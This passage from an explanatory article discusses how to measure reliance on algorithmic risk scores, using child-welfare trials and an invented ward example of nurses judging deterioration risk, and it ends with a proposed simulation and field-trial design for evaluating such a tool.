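The trial varied whether teams saw a score, and it is good evidence that a bare score can help. Because it did not also vary whether the score was right, it provides no evidence about whether the teams would have noticed a wrong one.

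A second trial had a different result. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score to help them decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Across 4,752 referrals, access to the score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The supervisors seem to have acted on the score itself, while the Colorado teams used it to look harder at other evidence. Later reports are a weaker measure of harm than hospital records because they depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to call.

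### Measuring reliance on ten patients

To measure how people use a tool, researchers often ask them for a judgement before and after showing them its output. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. Suppose a nurse judges the risk for each of ten invented patients this way. The correct risk is what somebody would reach by combining all the available evidence perfectly, and the researchers know it because they made up the patients. They have also planted errors in the tool's numbers for patients 7 to 10.

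| Patient | Correct risk | Tool's number | Nurse alone | Nurse with tool |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 6 | 5% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 7 | 40% | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| 8 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 15% | 45% | 15% | 30% |

We assume that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for calling the emergency team is 25%. We also assume, for now, that the tool gives advice, showing "call" above 25% and "wait" below it. The nurse applies the same rule to their own estimates.

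The simplest measure is *agreement*, which is how often the operator's final decision matches the tool's output. The nurse's final decision matches five of the tool's six right outputs (83%) and two of its four wrong ones (50%).

Agreement can be a coincidence, though. The nurse already agreed with the tool about patients 1, 5 and 6. Von Felten and colleagues point out that such cases can't show whether someone relied on the tool. *Switching* measures use only the other seven patients. For patients 2, 3 and 4, the tool was right and the nurse was initially wrong, and the nurse switched to the right answer for two of them (67%). For the last four, the tool was wrong and the nurse was initially right, and the nurse kept the right answer for two (50%).

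A third measure uses the percentages. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* calls it the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone moves towards the tool's number:

$$w=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{tool's number}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

For patient 2, the nurse moved from 10% to 30% when the tool showed 50%, so the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. The average weight is 0.45 for the right numbers and 0.38 for the wrong ones, so the nurse gave wrong numbers almost as much weight as right ones.

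*Signal detection theory* separates the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones (*sensitivity*) from a general tendency to accept them (*bias*). Let $H$ be the share of right outputs the nurse accepts and $F$ the share of wrong ones. Benk and Miller give the standard formulas:

$$d'=Z(H)-Z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H)+Z(F)].$$

The function $Z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the nurse, $H$ is 83% and $F$ is 50%, which gives a sensitivity $d'$ of 0.97 and a bias $c$ of −0.48. A sensitivity of zero would mean the nurse couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones. The negative bias means the nurse leans towards accepting outputs.

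That leaning isn't necessarily a fault. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies signal detection to advice from an AI, shows that accepting more of the advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person. Accepting more of it can make decisions worse when the person is more accurate.

### When there is no advice to agree with

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), most studies of reliance have used an AI that predicts a label. Agreement with the AI is a sensible measure of reliance in that case. But suppose a tool shows a nurse only percentages. It shows 40% for a patient, and the nurse's final estimate is 20%. These figures fall on opposite sides of a 25% threshold for action, but both are above a 15% threshold. If reliance is measured by agreement about whether to act, the researcher's choice of threshold therefore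 determines whether the nurse is counted as having relied on the tool.

Agreement can also miss large errors. If the correct risk is 80% and the tool shows 30%, this measure counts the output as right because both figures are above the threshold. A real patient's outcome doesn't show whether the decision was good either. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that good outcomes and good decisions differ, because outcomes depend partly on luck.

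The weight of advice can still be used when a tool reports only a number, but no single weight is right for every case. Moving halfway towards the tool's figure was too little for patient 2, whose correct risk was 50%, and too much for patient 10, whose risk the nurse had already estimated correctly.

It is better to compare the nurse's final estimate with the correct risk. The nurse is off by an average of 14 percentage points alone and 13 with the tool. The tool's own average error is 14.5 points, so the two together do slightly better than either alone.

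Decisions need a benchmark too. The nurse makes seven right decisions out of ten alone and seven with the tool, which suggests that the tool made no difference. But some mistakes are worse than others. If a false alarm costs one unit of harm and a miss costs three, waiting with patient 2 has an expected cost of 3 × 0.5, or 1.5 units, and calling costs only 0.5. The mistake therefore adds one unit. Calling the team for patient 10 adds only 0.4. Adding up the avoidable harm for all ten patients gives:

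| Who decides | Right decisions | Avoidable harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nurse alone | 7 of 10 | 2.4 |
| Tool's number alone | 6 of 10 | 2.6 |
| Nurse with tool | 7 of 10 | 1.6 |

So the tool cut avoidable harm by a third, by helping the nurse avoid worse mistakes than the ones it caused.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue for measuring reliance in this way in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They point out that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following an AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, can lead to contradictions. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in several studies with this result, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

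They split the loss into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from following it in the wrong cases. The nurse followed the tool in four of the seven disagreements, when three would have been ideal. Even the best choice of four would have included one mistake and lost at least 0.4 units. The other 1.2 units were lost by following the tool for the wrong patients, so telling this nurse to trust it less would address only a quarter of the loss.

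### Outcomes that nobody sees

Outside an experiment, the operator's decision often determines which outcomes researchers can observe. A defendant who stays in jail can't miss the trial, so the court never learns whether they would have appeared if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, which researchers call *selective labels*. The Allegheny hotline had the same problem with families it didn't investigate, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the problem in child welfare generally.

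Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports, investigates 300 and finds serious harm in 60. The rate among investigated families is 20%, but the rate among all reported families could be anywhere from 6% to 76%, because the county doesn't know the outcomes for the other 700. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on investigated cases predicts how likely harm is in a family that a worker has already decided to investigate, rather than in any reported family.

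This makes overrides especially hard to judge. The county can't assume that uninvestigated families resemble investigated ones with the same records, because the worker may have heard something worrying in the call. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers, instead of a single figure, for cases where decision-makers know more than the records show.

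Grimon and Mills used a similar approach to estimate what would have happened if the county had used the score alone to choose which families to investigate. The law did not allow them to test this. They assumed that the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and that the children it no longer investigated would be no worse off, which favours the algorithm. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, they estimated that using the score alone would produce no better results than leaving the decision to people who could see it.

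On a hospital ward, the outcome is usually visible, but the nurse's decision can change it. If a nurse calls the emergency team for 100 patients who each have an 18% risk of deteriorating, and the calls prevent a quarter of the 18 expected deteriorations, only 13 or 14 patients deteriorate. The tool then seems to have overestimated the risk. But if the team moves some patients to intensive care as a precaution, and the hospital counts every transfer as a deterioration, the tool could seem to have underestimated it.

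### People change as they use a tool

A nurse may treat a tool differently after six months than on the first day. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials had addressed this possibility. They wrote about tools that recommend an action, but people can also get used to a tool that only reports a number.

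Here is an invented example, showing the share of patients for whom nurses make the right decision:

| Nurses' experience | With the tool today | Without it today |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never used it before | 78% | 70% |
| Used it for months | 74% | 66% |

The *immediate effect* is the change when a nurse who has never used the tool is given it, here a gain of eight points. The *habituation effect* is the change that comes with long use, here a loss of four points. Together they give the overall effect of introducing the tool, a gain of four points. The *skilling effect* is the difference between experienced users who lose the tool and nurses who never had it. Here it is a loss of four points, which suggests the experienced users' own judgement has got worse.

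In many trials, researchers decide at random for each patient whether to show the tool's output. Each nurse then works with the tool for some patients and without it for others, and the experience carries over from one patient to the next. If seeing the output for half of the patients takes nurses halfway to the habits they would form with long use, they will be right 76% of the time with the tool and 68% without it, and the trial will show a gain of eight points, twice the real gain.

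Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design, in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others either gain or lose it at different times. Comparing these groups gives all four effects. The design needs more people, because fewer of them contribute to each comparison. It also assumes that one person's use of the tool doesn't affect anyone else's decisions, which is doubtful for nurses who share a ward.

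The Colorado trial could have had this problem too, because the same workers saw scores for some families and not for others. Grimon and Mills checked whether the effect changed over time. The effect was similar for children who entered in the first three quarters of the trial and absent for those who entered in the last, perhaps because too little time was left for hospital visits. Their estimates for each quarter were too uncertain to rule out learning.

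### Errors that are too common

If one number in 200 is wrong, the chance of seeing no error in 100 cases is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{100}\approx 0.61.$$

In a realistic experiment of that length, 61% of operators would never see an error, so the researchers would learn nothing about how those operators respond to one. Each operator would have to judge about 600 cases for 95% of them to see at least one error.

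Researchers save time by planting many more errors, but this changes what they measure. Participants who have noticed one of the tool's errors start to watch it, as the life-support students did. If a fifth of the numbers are wrong, most of the results come from people who already have good reason to be suspicious.

A better method is to show each participant a long run of correct numbers and then a single wrong one. This gives only one useful observation per person, so the study needs many participants. With 100 nurses, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

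### A study plan for the ward tool

The ward's tool needs a simulation to find out whether nurses catch wrong numbers, and a field trial to find out whether patients benefit.

For the simulation, the hospital recruits 300 working ward nurses and randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. One group has no tool, one sees only a figure such as "18%", and one sees the redesigned display. Each nurse judges 100 invented patients over five sessions, using a chart and a short video of each patient, with interruptions like those on a real ward. For each patient, the nurse gives a probability and decides whether to call the emergency team. The hospital states beforehand how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, for example three times as bad.

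All the numbers are right for at least the first 60 patients. At a random point after that, the tool shows 4% for a patient whose correct risk is 40%, because it has used an old breathing rate. The video shows the patient breathing fast. For the last patient, the tool shows 40% instead of 4%. Two errors in 100 is still four times the rate of one in 200, but nobody has seen a wrong number before the first error, and no decisions follow the second.

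The main measure is how many nurses call the team for the patient whose risk is wrongly shown as 4%. The group without a tool is needed to show how many would have called anyway. With 100 nurses in each group, the study would probably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. The study also measures the avoidable harm across all the patients whose numbers are right, and how far the nurses' estimates are from the correct risks. In each session, nurses in the two groups with a tool also estimate the risk for two patients before seeing the tool's number, and these estimates are used to calculate the weight of advice. They never do this for the patients with planted errors, because being asked first might change how they respond.

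The results then have to be adjusted to a realistic error rate. Let $G$ be the harm the tool prevents per patient when its number is right, $L$ the harm it adds when the number is wrong, and $q$ the share of wrong numbers. The tool does more harm than good when

$$q>\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Suppose that the tool prevents two units of harm per 100 right numbers, so $G$ is 0.02. Suppose also that 80% of nurses without the tool call for the patient wrongly shown as 4%, but only 30% of those with it do, and that each missed call adds 0.6 units of harm. The tool then causes 50 more missed calls per 100 nurses, so $L$ is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If all wrong numbers were like this one, the tool would do more harm than good once about 6% of its numbers were wrong. An error rate of one in 200 is well below that limit, but a lasting fault in the records could push the rate above it.

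The field trial runs on 24 wards for a year and uses only the tool's real numbers. The hospitals assign whole wards at random, because nurses on the same ward talk to each other. The year is divided into four three-month periods, and three wards follow each of eight schedules: always have the tool, never have it, start in the second, third or fourth period, or stop in one of those periods. The main outcome is deaths and cardiac arrests among all patients, whether or not anyone called the team. Transfers to intensive care don't count, because a call can cause one. Throughout the trial, analysts recalculate the scores from the original records to catch faults like the false zeros.

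Twenty-four wards may be too few to prove that the tool saves lives, so the hospitals should agree beforehand on the largest increase in deaths and arrests they could accept in exchange for its expected benefits. Any of these results would count against deployment:

- In the simulation, avoidable harm at the realistic error rate is no lower with the tool than without it.
- The share of wrong numbers at which the tool becomes harmful is lower than the share the hospital can reliably detect.
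- The field trial can't rule out an increase in deaths and arrests above the agreed limit.
- Wards that lose the tool do worse than wards that never had it, and the hospital has no plan for days when it is unavailable.
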